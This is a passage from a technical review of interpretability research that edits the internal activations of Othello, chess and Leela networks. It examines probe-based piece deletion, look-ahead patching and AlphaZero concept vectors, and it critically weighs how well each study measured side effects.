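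Overlapping rules like these could make the network more tolerant of a small spillover, because a neuron that misfires is only one of many contributing to the output. They could also make it more sensitive, because a neuron that responds to a line of discs adds up evidence from several squares. Three small shifts might together switch it on or off, even if none is large enough to change the probe's label for a square.

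Singh and colleagues also tested how selective these neurons are. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and measured how far the move's probability fell in positions with that pattern but not the other. As a control, they measured the same drop in positions with only the other pattern.

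| Effect of removing the neurons | Their own pattern, all 60 squares | Control pattern, all 60 squares | Their own pattern, 48 outer squares | Control pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

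The paper's abstract describes the damage as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger on a neuron's own pattern. That ratio holds for severe drops on the 48 outer squares, but the average fall in probability is only about twice as large. Removing the neurons for a diagonal therefore also considerably harms prediction of the same move when a row or column makes it legal. The effects were less distinct between patterns for the 12 playable squares around the centre, where the neurons' roles seem to overlap more. Even on the neurons' own pattern, most moves kept over 10% of their original probability, which suggests that other parts of the network help to predict them.

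This damage barely affects legal-move accuracy, which stayed at 99.4% on the neurons' own patterns and 99.7% on the controls. In one case, D1's pre-softmax score fell from 8.56 to 4.05, but illegal moves scored only about 2.19, so D1 still counted as a correct prediction. The top-N error would not detect the same kind of damage after a board edit. A comparable control for board edits would flip one disc and compare the moves that depend on it with legal moves that don't.

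### Boards that contradict the move history

An edited board is usually inconsistent with the move list, most clearly when the edit erases a disc. The network might represent this inconsistency separately from the board, where a board probe would not detect it.

Cao and colleagues studied a related problem by putting illegal moves into the input. A linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy. Another probe sorted moves into four classes with 78% accuracy: legal moves, moves onto an occupied square, moves that failed to outflank a disc, and moves that only the opponent could make.

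Cao and colleagues' experiments bear only indirectly on edited boards, because they use move histories that break the rules. After a board edit, the history is legal but the altered activations conflict with it. Cao and colleagues did not edit any activations and left that for future work, but their probe could be used to check an ordinary board edit. If flipping or erasing a disc moved the probe's output towards "illegal", the edit would have disturbed more than the colours of the discs.

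The contradiction would matter less if the network represented a position in the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar tested this in a chess network in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026). Activations for the same position reached by different move sequences were more alike than activations for random pairs of positions. The difference was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in early layers and grew to more than 5 in some of the deepest layers.

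The result shows that the activations are similar, but it doesn't establish that they are interchangeable. Different routes to the same position often include many of the same moves in a different order, which may explain part of the similarity.

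## What happens to legality when a piece is deleted inside a chess language model?

When researchers delete a piece from a chess language model's internal board, about nine in ten of the model's next moves are legal on the board without that piece, compared with about four in ten when the model is not edited. The remaining illegal moves may come from the model still moving the deleted piece, or from new mistakes the edit causes in how it moves other pieces.

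These experiments also extend the Othello results to networks trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the Othello network trained on championship games performed poorly because it had too little data, so he trained his chess models on about 120 times as many games.

### Deleting the piece that is about to move

Karvonen finds the network's most likely next move, for example a pawn move from c2 to c3. He removes that pawn from a copy of the real board to make the target board, and subtracts the probe direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream. The written game in the input stays the same, so it still implies that the pawn is on c2. He then samples five moves from the edited network according to its output probabilities and checks whether each move is legal on the real board and on the target board. He repeats this in 5,000 positions.

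Karvonen explains why the choice of piece matters in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, the blog post that preceded his paper. If a random piece were deleted, most of the network's usual moves would still be legal, so an edit that did nothing could get a high score. Deleting the piece that is about to move makes the network's most likely move illegal, so a failed edit gets a low score.

| Network | Edit | Legal moves on the original board | Legal moves on the target board |
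|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

On the target board, the edit reduces the larger network's illegal-move rate from 59.5% to 8.0%, a drop of about 87%. In the smaller network, the drop is about 84%. Chance has little influence on these figures. Even if the five moves from each position count as one observation, the standard error of the 8.0% rate is only about 0.4 percentage points.

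### Why the edited network looks worse on the original board

Measured against the original board, the larger network's legal move rate falls from 99.9% to 85.4%. Part of this drop is intended, because moves onto or through the vacated square are legal only on the target board.

The table gives a minimum for how much of the fall has this cause. Let b be the share of moves that are legal only on the target board, and c the share that are legal only on the original board. Moves that are legal on both boards count equally towards the two rates, so they cancel out:

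b − c = 92.0% − 85.4% = 6.6%

Since c cannot be negative, b is at least 6.6%. Of the edited network's moves, 14.6% are illegal on the original board, so at least 45% of those are legal on the board the edit was meant to produce. For the smaller network, the minimum share is 47% (8.6 of 18.2 percentage points). The true shares may be much higher, and Karvonen attributes the fall to moves onto occupied squares.

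### Side effects on the represented board

Karvonen found one side effect when he read the board from the edited network. In the c2 pawn example, the probe no longer detected a pawn on c2, but the other white pawns also became less distinct in its output. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* he calls the edit "fairly crude, even if successful". The overlap between probe directions that researchers found in Othello-GPT could explain the effect on the other pawns.

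The evidence for this side effect is a heat map of one position. Karvonen doesn't report how often the probe's label for another square changed across the 5,000 positions. A pawn can look less distinct on the heat map while "pawn" is still the probe's most likely label for that square, so the map doesn't show whether the blurring caused any illegal moves.

The edit could also leave the state of c2 itself unclear, because it lowers the score for "my pawn" without specifying which of the other 12 labels should replace it. In their preprint, Davis and colleagues found that the direction for a piece is roughly the sum of one direction for its type and another for its colour. Subtracting "white pawn" therefore removes evidence for "white" and "pawn", but doesn't necessarily add evidence for "empty". Karvonen tried adding the "empty" direction as well, but got worse results.

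Chess notation can indicate what the network represents on c2 after the edit. Players write Qc2 when a queen moves to c2 without capturing and Qxc2 when it captures a piece there. If the edited network wrote Qxc2, it would be treating the square as occupied by an enemy piece. Karvonen doesn't report how often this happened.

### Measuring legality by probability

Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale, with a 12-layer network that they trained on 94 million Lichess games. Their notation gives each square its own token, so a move from e2 to e4 is two tokens, e2 and then e4. Like Karvonen, they deleted the piece that the network was most likely to move.

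Instead of sampling moves, they add up the probability of every token that can form part of a legal move. They call this the legal move probability mass (LMPM):

LMPM(B) = Σ(v in G(B)) y(v)

B is the board used for scoring, G(B) is the set of tokens that can form part of a legal move on it, and y(v) is the probability the network gives to token v. Suppose an edit deletes the pawn on c2, and the network then chooses a piece to move. If it gives 50% to g1, 40% to d2 and 10% to c2, and the pieces on g1 and d2 can move, the LMPM on the target board is 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90.

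The edit uses this rule:

x ← x + γu, with γ = η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is the negative of the probe direction for the piece. Dividing u by its length ‖u‖ leaves only its direction. LayerNorm rescales the activations to a standard size, and η is the ratio of the edit's length to the length of the rescaled vector. Davis and colleagues chose η = 0.5.

In an experiment with 498,058 edits of several kinds, including a no-change control, the unedited network's average LMPM was 0.997 on the original board. After a probe edit, the average was 0.888 on the target board. In a second experiment, the unedited network scored 0.410 on the target board, almost the same as Karvonen's baseline. If that figure also applies to the first experiment, the probe edit removed about 81% of the probability on illegal moves.

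The results of individual edits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.19 around an average of 0.888. Since no edit can score above 1, this much variation is possible only if some edits scored below 0.57. Many edits therefore worked almost perfectly, while some largely failed.

### Whole moves and single tokens

Karvonen's 92.0% and Davis and colleagues' 0.888 are not directly comparable. Karvonen samples moves from the network's probabilities, so his legal move rate estimates the total probability of all legal moves. The LMPM is also a total probability, but it covers only the next token. A starting square counts as legal if the piece on it has at least one legal move, even if the network would then output an illegal destination.

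Suppose an edited network gives 90% of its probability to legal starting squares and then picks a legal destination 95% of the time. Its LMPM for the starting square is 0.90, but only 85.5% of its complete moves are legal. The whole-move test is stricter because it also checks the destination, while the LMPM gives an exact value for each position without sampling.

Neither measure shows whether the moves are good. In an example from Davis and colleagues, White opens with e4 and Black replies with d5. The unedited network gives a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the d5 pawn. They then edit four squares at once so that the board looks as if Black had replied with e5, which leaves the e4 pawn without a legal move. The edited network gives almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

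Moving the d2 pawn is legal, so the edit gets a high score. But when people reach this position in real games, they usually move the knight from g1 to f3. The edited network may therefore respond differently than it would after the real moves e4 and e5. Davis and colleagues don't compare its output with the network's predictions for that opening, so the example doesn't show whether the responses differ. That comparison would be a good test for side effects that can't be detected by checking legality.

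### Random vectors and later positions

As a control, Davis and colleagues replaced the probe direction with a random vector of the same length. The network's most likely token stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% after a probe edit. The size of the edit alone therefore doesn't explain why the most likely token changes.

The random-vector control doesn't show that the probe edit affects only the deleted piece. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04, so it barely changes the network's representation of any single piece. The direction for a real piece could disturb other pieces much more, because it may overlap with their directions.

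Davis and colleagues also tried a vector recorded six tokens later in the same game. This reduced the LMPM to 0.550 on the original board and 0.620 on the later one. They conclude that such a patch contains too much information and disrupts the network.

This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the experiment adds the later vector to the current one, whereas activation patching usually replaces the current vector. The network then holds a mixture of two positions, and a real replacement might work better. Second, six tokens are normally three turns, so the later vector comes from a point where the other player is about to move. The mixture therefore contains conflicting information about whose turn it is as well as where the pieces are.

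### Strength and layer

An edit to delete a piece leaves it in play if the edit is too weak, and causes side effects if it is too strong. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports that the network made the same illegal moves as before when the edit was too weak and produced random characters when it was too strong.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied the range between these extremes. They used 500 games and increased η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. With a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the average LMPM on the target board was about 92%. Except on the first move, the range of suitable strengths was narrow, and it became narrower as the game went on. They approximate its centre with this formula:

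H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

Here x is the move number. The formula gives about 0.56 for x = 1, 0.39 for x = 2 and 0.30 for x = 5. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each later token contributes less to the residual stream and that the information in the stream becomes more nuanced during the game, so a strong edit can overwrite more of it. They didn't test either explanation.

This may help explain the lower average of 0.888 in the later study, which used η = 0.5 throughout. That is stronger than the formula recommends from the second move on, and many of the edits came after the second move. If the excess strength lowered the score, some of the remaining illegal probability would be a side effect of editing too strongly. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the tests by Davis and colleagues, who report that weaker edits had little or no effect and that the network produced nonsense only at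 much higher strengths, such as above 5.

The best strength also varies between positions. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move and looked for one that gave legal moves, he reached about 98%. He presents this as an upper bound because the method chooses the strength after checking whether the moves are legal. The result suggests that up to three quarters of the larger network's 8% of illegal moves come from using the same strength everywhere. But if he sampled new moves at each strength, some of the improvement may be luck.

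He also tried to choose the strength without checking the answers:

s = (x · p − t) / (v · p)

Here p is the probe direction for the piece, v is the vector the edit subtracts, and t is the score the probe should give the piece afterwards. He set t to −10 so that the probe would indicate equally strongly in every position that the piece was gone. This was 1 to 2% worse than using a fixed strength, so giving the piece the same probe score in every position doesn't make the edit affect the moves equally.

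The choice of layer matters as well. Karvonen's main results come from edits to several layers, but he also edited the smaller network one layer at a time:

| Edited layer | Legal moves on the target board | Change from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
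| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

An edit that did nothing would leave the score at 41.0%. The scores for layers 1 and 2 are lower, so the edits there must have made many other moves illegal. One reason may be that an edit to a single layer has to be stronger than one spread over several. The score for layer 8 is close to the baseline, which suggests that an edit there comes too late to have much effect.

In their preprint, Davis and colleagues report a similar pattern, with the best results at layers 3 to 7. But their edits at the earliest layers had very little effect instead of doing damage, perhaps because they were weaker. Their probe read the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, so its accuracy did not reliably indicate the best layer for editing.

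### Edits with sparse autoencoders

Overlapping directions are one possible cause of side effects, so separating the network's features might allow cleaner edits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to do this. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Ideally, each number represents one simple feature. Davis and colleagues trained autoencoders that turn 768 numbers into 12,288, of which an average of about 14 are nonzero.

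They used these lists to build two new kinds of vector for deleting a piece. To build the first, they trained a linear probe on the lists and translated its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. To build the second, they compared the average list when a board feature was present with the average when it was absent.

The edits based on autoencoders had almost no intended effect. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 41% for them, compared with 88% for ordinary probe edits, but the unedited network already scores 41.0% on the target board. On average, it puts about 60% of its probability on its most likely move, which becomes illegal when the piece is deleted, and the other 40% or so mostly on moves that remain legal.

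Both kinds of autoencoder edit scored slightly higher than no edit, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 7.19 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.40 × 10⁻¹⁹). With 403,848 samples, even a tiny difference can produce such p-values. If the groups were similar in size and varied about as much as the unedited results, the gains were well under one percentage point. Davis and colleagues also consider the gains too small to be useful.

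The researchers think the main problem is that an autoencoder learns without being told what the pieces are, so it can combine unrelated facts in one feature whenever this helps it reconstruct the activations. As further evidence of this problem, probes trained on the autoencoder's features read at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for ordinary probes. The experiment provides little evidence about whether autoencoders reduce side effects, because a fair comparison would need an autoencoder edit that successfully deletes the piece.

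### What the remaining illegal moves could be

After an ordinary probe edit, 8.0% of the larger Karvonen network's moves and 9.6% of the smaller network's are illegal on the target board. In Davis and colleagues' network, illegal tokens receive 11.2% of the probability. Neither paper separates the possible causes.

If the network still moves the deleted piece, the edit is incomplete. If it moves a bishop through a pawn that the edit should have left alone, the edit has had a side effect. An error is harder to classify when the deleted piece was shielding its own king from an enemy rook. The king is now in check on the target board, so most of the player's usual moves are illegal. A network that continues with one of these moves may have deleted the piece correctly but failed to account for the check.

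Karvonen's two legal move rates don't distinguish these cases. Given the table, the larger network's illegal moves on the target board could all be illegal on the original board too, which would make them new mistakes, or they could all be legal on the original board, which would mean they come from the deleted piece or an unnoticed check. Counting the moves that are illegal on both boards would narrow this down, and Karvonen already had the sampled moves needed to do it.

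In Davis and colleagues' random-vector experiment, the most likely token after a probe edit was almost never the same as before, so the deleted piece was almost never still the network's first choice. But its square could still have received most of the 11.2%. Because their notation names the starting square, Davis and colleagues could measure this directly by reporting the probability of the deleted piece's square separately from that of all other illegal tokens.

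In the preprint, Davis and colleagues break down the results of about 286,000 edits that deleted black pieces. The edits worked consistently for most pieces and squares, but they worked worst for black queens on White's back rank, especially on a1. Black pawns promote on that rank, and the unedited network makes most of its own mistakes just after promotions, so these failures may come partly from a poor representation of the position before the edit.

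Deleting a piece that the network was not about to move, such as a pawn on a2, would make the side effects easier to see. Nearly all of the network's usual moves would stay legal, and most new illegal moves would be side effects because the deleted piece would rarely have moved anyway. Both papers instead delete the piece that is about to move. This is the best way to test whether the deletion works, but an illegal move could come from either a failed deletion or damage to the network's representation of other pieces.

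## What does disrupting look-ahead in Leela do to its choice of move?

Disrupting Leela's representation of a future move makes the network much less likely to choose the right current move, at least in difficult tactical puzzles. Researchers made these edits to test whether the network looks ahead, so a worse choice of move was the intended effect. They did much less to measure the edits' other effects.

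### Puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because the rook move follows.

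The puzzles were selected by comparing Leela, which has 109 million parameters, with a 390,000-parameter chess network, to find ones that simple rules of thumb won't solve. A puzzle was discarded if the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because unless that reply is obvious, there is no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed, 2.5% of the original set. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz's follow-up study, reuses these puzzles but gives stricter limits, 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.

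The filters favour puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply captures the piece the solver has just moved. The edits generally have much stronger effects in these puzzles than in the other 17%, so the averages mostly describe what happens when a player gives up a piece.

### Choosing the altered position

An activation patch needs a second position to copy from. Jenner and colleagues generate a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They then keep a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

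- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- Leela's value output doesn't improve much (the probability of winning minus the probability of losing rises by at most 0.1).

The third condition removes positions where the change makes some other move extremely good, for example by putting the opponent's queen where the player can capture it. The position used is the remaining candidate that changes the small network's move probabilities least. The small network therefore gives almost the same move probabilities for the original and changed positions, while Leela no longer favours the winning move.

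This only roughly limits what a patch can transfer from one position to the other. A network with 390,000 parameters misses a good deal about a chess position, so two positions it treats alike can still differ in ways unrelated to the third move.

### Patching one square at a time

The researchers then patch vectors from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. They score each patch by how far it reduces the log odds of the correct move:

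Reduction = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

Here p is the move's probability without the patch, and p′ is its probability with the patch. A move at 50% has log odds of 0. If a patch reduces them by 1.88, the new log odds are −1.88, and the new probability is:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

A move that starts at 90%, however, remains Leela's first choice after the same reduction, because its log odds fall from 2.20 to 0.32, which is a probability of 58%. The average reduction therefore doesn't show how often the network changed its move, which Jenner and colleagues don't report.

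In the early layers, patching the square where the two positions differ has the largest effect. This is expected, because the inputs differ only there. In the last layers, patching the first move's target square (g6 in the example) has the largest effect. This is also expected, because Leela computes a move's final score from the vectors at the squares the piece leaves and lands on.

The evidence for look-ahead comes from the layers in between, where the target square of the third move becomes important. No piece will land on h4 until White's next turn, yet patching that square at layer 10 reduces the log odds of the knight move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square at this layer reduces the log odds by an average of 1.88.

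For comparison, the researchers took the largest reduction in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares. These maxima average 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against the most damaging of 61. It also shows that the most damaging patch elsewhere usually makes the correct move less likely.

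The effects vary a lot around the average of 1.88. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that they tend to be large where they appear, but that some puzzles show practically none, even after the filtering. Sandmann and colleagues found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, in puzzles where a middle layer gives the correct solution but Leela's final output does not.

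### Removing a single attention entry

If information about the third move is stored on h4, it has to reach g6 before the network scores the knight move. Leela's attention heads move information between squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 heads, and each head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much each square takes in from every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, a head in layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect.

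They then set to zero the single entry in that head's table through which the first move's target square takes in information from the third move's target square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the table's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The single entry is one of about 1.5 million in the network, but in most puzzles zeroing it reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network often finds the move without that route.

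In the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, however, removing the 4,095 other entries does more damage than removing the single one. It also does more damage in these puzzles than across the full set. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions. This is relevant to side effects because a part of the network that seems dispensable in one kind of position can still matter in another.

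Another experiment blocks information in the opposite direction, from the third move's target square to the squares that the piece could affect from there. Some of Leela's heads follow the movement of one type of piece, and the researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, they zero the entries in the rook heads that carry information out of h4. They keep the link to the rook's starting square so that the network can still represent the move.

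In puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move, blocking these connections reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Two controls, blocking the heads for other pieces and blocking a random square, had little effect. Both remove the same kind of connection but keep the information being tested.

A cruder edit uses a probe that Jenner and colleagues trained to find the third move's target square. The probe is 92% accurate, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but that random changes have similarly large effects. The damage therefore doesn't show that the edit removed the future move in particular.

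### Longer lines

Cruz extends the patching to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. The seventh-move tests use a separate set of about 2,200 puzzles selected with looser filters, because long puzzles are rare.

To compare similar puzzles, Cruz labels each one by the squares its moves land on. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. Patching L12H12 reduces the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average in 112 puzzles, the largest effect of any head in the three-move sets. No single head has a strong effect in 123 puzzles.

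Patching the fifth move's target square also has very different effects depending on the two moves before it:

| Moves 3, 4 and 5 | Example of a puzzle set | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver then plays on another square | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The solver captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Barely any |

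The same order holds for the third move and, less consistently, for the seventh. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, and Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe can also read the target squares of the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching those squares has no significant direct effect at any depth when the solver doesn't also move there.

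A head's importance also depends on whether the line ends in checkmate. L12H12 matters more when it does, and L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. Editing either head would therefore do more damage in some positions than in others, and the average damage over a mixed set of puzzles would depend partly on how many of each kind the set contains.

### Alternative lines

The most informative of these experiments about side effects uses positions with two good first moves. Cruz looked for puzzles where Leela assigns at least 30% probability to each of two moves and predicts a clear continuation after both. None of the solutions ends in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the published results cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

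Suppose the two lines are A and B. Patching the target square of B's third move often raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. The altered positions in this experiment make both first moves much less attractive to Leela, so a patch that only brought in a general signal that the position had got worse should lower the odds of both. The rise for A's first move suggests that the patch mainly affected line B.

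Part of the rise occurs because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If A and B each have 45% and the patch lowers B's score before softmax by 1, A rises to 63% although its own score hasn't changed. The result shows that B's score fell more than A's, but A's may have fallen too. The changes were also smaller than in puzzles with one good move. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela already gave one of the two moves a noticeably higher probability.

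### What the log odds leave out

The log-odds reduction follows the correct move, but other moves also affect it. If z is a move's score before softmax, the log odds of the correct move c are:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = z(c) − ln Σ(m ≠ c) e^z(m)

The sum covers every other legal move, so the log odds can fall because the correct move's score drops or because a rival's score rises. Suppose the correct move has a probability of 50%, one rival has 10%, and the remaining moves share 40%. If a patch raises the rival's score by 2 and leaves all other scores unchanged, the correct move falls to 31%, the rival rises to 45%, and the log odds fall by 0.82.

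Cruz found a case of this in the last layer, where patching squares that have no part in the solution suddenly has a larger effect. This effect usually comes from the square where Leela's preferred move in the altered position would land. The patch adds support for a different move and may also remove support for the right one. The same could happen at layer 10, where the patched vector contains whatever the network has computed about h4 in the altered position, including which pieces attack or defend it.

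Zeroing an attention entry avoids this problem because it copies nothing from another position. But it blocks all the information the head would have moved between the two squares, and the network may use some of that information for purposes other than the third move.

The puzzles also make side effects hard to see. Each has only one move that keeps the solver's advantage, and an edit could lower that move's probability either by removing Leela's representation of the future move or by making Leela play worse in general. The comparisons with other squares and heads make general disruption an unlikely explanation for the largest effects, but they don't measure how much general disruption occurs alongside those effects.

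In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeat the edits and measure the value output, tracking the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results are similar, with an average reduction of 0.49 for L12H12. Hiding the winning line should lower the estimate, so the drop isn't evidence of a side effect. But another head, L14H3, is very important to the value and does not stand out for the choice of move. Someone who edited that head and checked only the chosen move could miss most of the damage. That damage could also affect the full engine, because its search relies on the value as well as the policy.

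Jenner also told Filan about an informal test on a few puzzles with two winning first moves. Leela's estimate of the position's value stayed high when the researchers disrupted one of the moves and fell when they disrupted both. This suggests that disrupting one line left the evaluation of the other intact, but the team never tested this systematically or included it in the paper.

Cruz doesn't report the value output. Both studies report little about the other legal moves, apart from the second line in Cruz's 609 puzzles and the rival moves in the last layer. Neither tests quiet positions, where no tactic decides the game, or uses an edited network to play whole games. Jenner and colleagues played their fine-tuned Leela against the original, but only to check that the fine-tuning had not weakened it.

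### How to test for collateral harm

These edits were not meant to improve Leela's play. Jenner told Filan that it would be nice to add a vector that makes the network choose a particular different move, but that the team had no such result. The researchers also need to know the solution before they can patch the network, because its third move determines which square they patch.

For every patched run in the existing experiments, researchers could usefully record whether Leela's new first choice is still the correct move, the best move in the altered position, or some other move. If Leela chose the altered position's best move, that would mean the patch had brought in that position's plan. If it often chose some other move, that would point to a more general disturbance.

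Quiet positions need a different edit. One option would be to switch off L12H12 completely, which requires no knowledge of the solution. Researchers could measure how often Leela's first choice changes, how much worse the new move is according to a strong engine, and how far the value output shifts. Switching off other heads in the same layer would provide a control. Playing whole games would then show whether small losses in ordinary positions add up.

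The result is hard to predict. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place but matters less when simpler heuristics already give the answer. If so, removing it should do little harm in quiet positions. But L12H12 seems to have another function when there is no sacrifice, and removing the whole head would remove that too. If Leela then played worse, the cause could be the loss of either look-ahead or this other function, so the test would also need a version that removes only the entries linked to future moves. In a quiet position, those moves could come from Leela's own most likely continuation.

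## What do concept and skill vectors do to playing strength?

Concept and skill vectors can make a chess network play better, whereas the edits to Leela's look-ahead could only be expected to make its moves worse. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test positions. A skill vector raised the win rate of Karvonen's larger model by 2.7 percentage points in normal games and by 26.5 points in games that began with random moves. In AlphaZero, amplifying a concept helped in positions whose solutions call for that concept, but the published results don't cover other positions.

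### Finding a concept vector in AlphaZero

Many human chess concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, as McGrath and colleagues found, although the network never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, look for concept vectors in a different way and then use them to edit the network. For each concept, they search for the smallest vector that satisfies a list of inequalities:

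minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every pair

Here z⁺ is an activation from an example with the concept, z⁻ is an activation from one without it, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. In each pair, the vector must give the example with the concept at least as high a score as the one without it. A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities as written, so a usable version also needs a margin, such as a score difference of at least 1.

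Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and that z⁺ − z⁻ is (2, 1) in one pair and (2, −1) in another. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). The first number gets a positive weight because it is higher in both pairs when the concept is present, and the second gets a weight of zero because it is higher in one pair and lower in the other.

The examples can come from positions that people have labelled, but the method also works without labels. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse line from the same search. They discard pairs in which the two lines look about equally good, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

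Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to produce a sparse vector, one that is mostly zeros. An activation at layer 19, the last layer in the main part of the network, has 16,384 numbers, and adding a sparse vector leaves most of them unchanged. This could limit side effects but doesn't rule them out, because later layers may use the few changed numbers for other purposes.

The vector could also combine several concepts. Schut and colleagues look for a single concept behind each plan but acknowledge that a plan may involve more than one. If the plans that gain space in the examples usually weaken the enemy king too, the vector may represent both. To make this less likely, they compare the preferred line with worse lines that branch off at several different moves.

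### Amplifying a concept

To amplify a concept, Schut and colleagues mix its vector into AlphaZero's activation and control the vector's length. Leaving aside any overall rescaling, such an edit has this form:

x′ = x + β · (‖x‖ / ‖v‖) · v

As in Davis and colleagues' piece deletions, the strength β is the edit's length divided by the activation's length. Without this scaling, the same strength could change the activation slightly for one concept and overwhelm it for another.

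The researchers tested the edit on the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess positions grouped by strategic theme, with known solution moves for each position. They compared AlphaZero's choices with these solutions and found that higher-quality concept vectors produced larger gains. A vector is poor if it fails to detect the concept in new positions, even if it satisfies all the inequalities used to find it. The link between quality and gain suggests that the improvement comes from the concept, since quality would not be expected to matter if the gains came from pushing the activation in an arbitrary direction.

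A stronger edit can lower the score. At layer 23, in the part of the network that computes the policy, the score was 59.42 with β = 0.01 and 40.33 with β = 2.0. The table doesn't state the unit, but the second score is about a third lower. If β works as in the formula above, β = 2.0 adds a vector twice as long as the activation. When the two are perpendicular, the edited activation has a cosine of only 0.45 with the original, so much of what the network had computed about the position may be lost. At β = 0.01, the activation barely changes, so 59.42 may be close to the score without an edit. If so, the strong edit made AlphaZero worse even in positions where the concept was relevant.

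An edit's possible side effects depend on its layer. An edit at layer 19 can change both the move probabilities and the value, but an edit in the policy part can change only the move probabilities, because AlphaZero computes the value separately.

### Positions without the concept

Schut and colleagues report amplification results only for positions that contain the concept. These positions can show whether the edit has its intended effect, but they are poorly suited to finding side effects. For example, if the concept is recapturing and the solution to every test position is to take back a piece, a network that recaptured whenever it could would do very well on the test, but in ordinary play it would often miss a stronger move.

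To find such mistakes, researchers would have to apply the same vector in positions where recapturing is possible but wrong, and in positions where it is irrelevant. If AlphaZero solved fewer of these positions with the vector than without it, the difference would measure the side effect. The Strategic Test Suite already contains positions with other themes, which researchers could use for a first version of this test. They would need to check these positions first, because some might still involve recaptures.

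Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison in another experiment, which retrains a network instead of editing its activations. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions, then tested it on others and on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the results they show, the network improved on both test sets, and by more than a copy trained on random positions, so learning a concept helped beyond the positions that illustrate it. This may not hold for amplification, because retraining can teach a network when to use a concept, whereas amplification adds the same direction whether or not the concept fits the position.

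### Karvonen's skill vector

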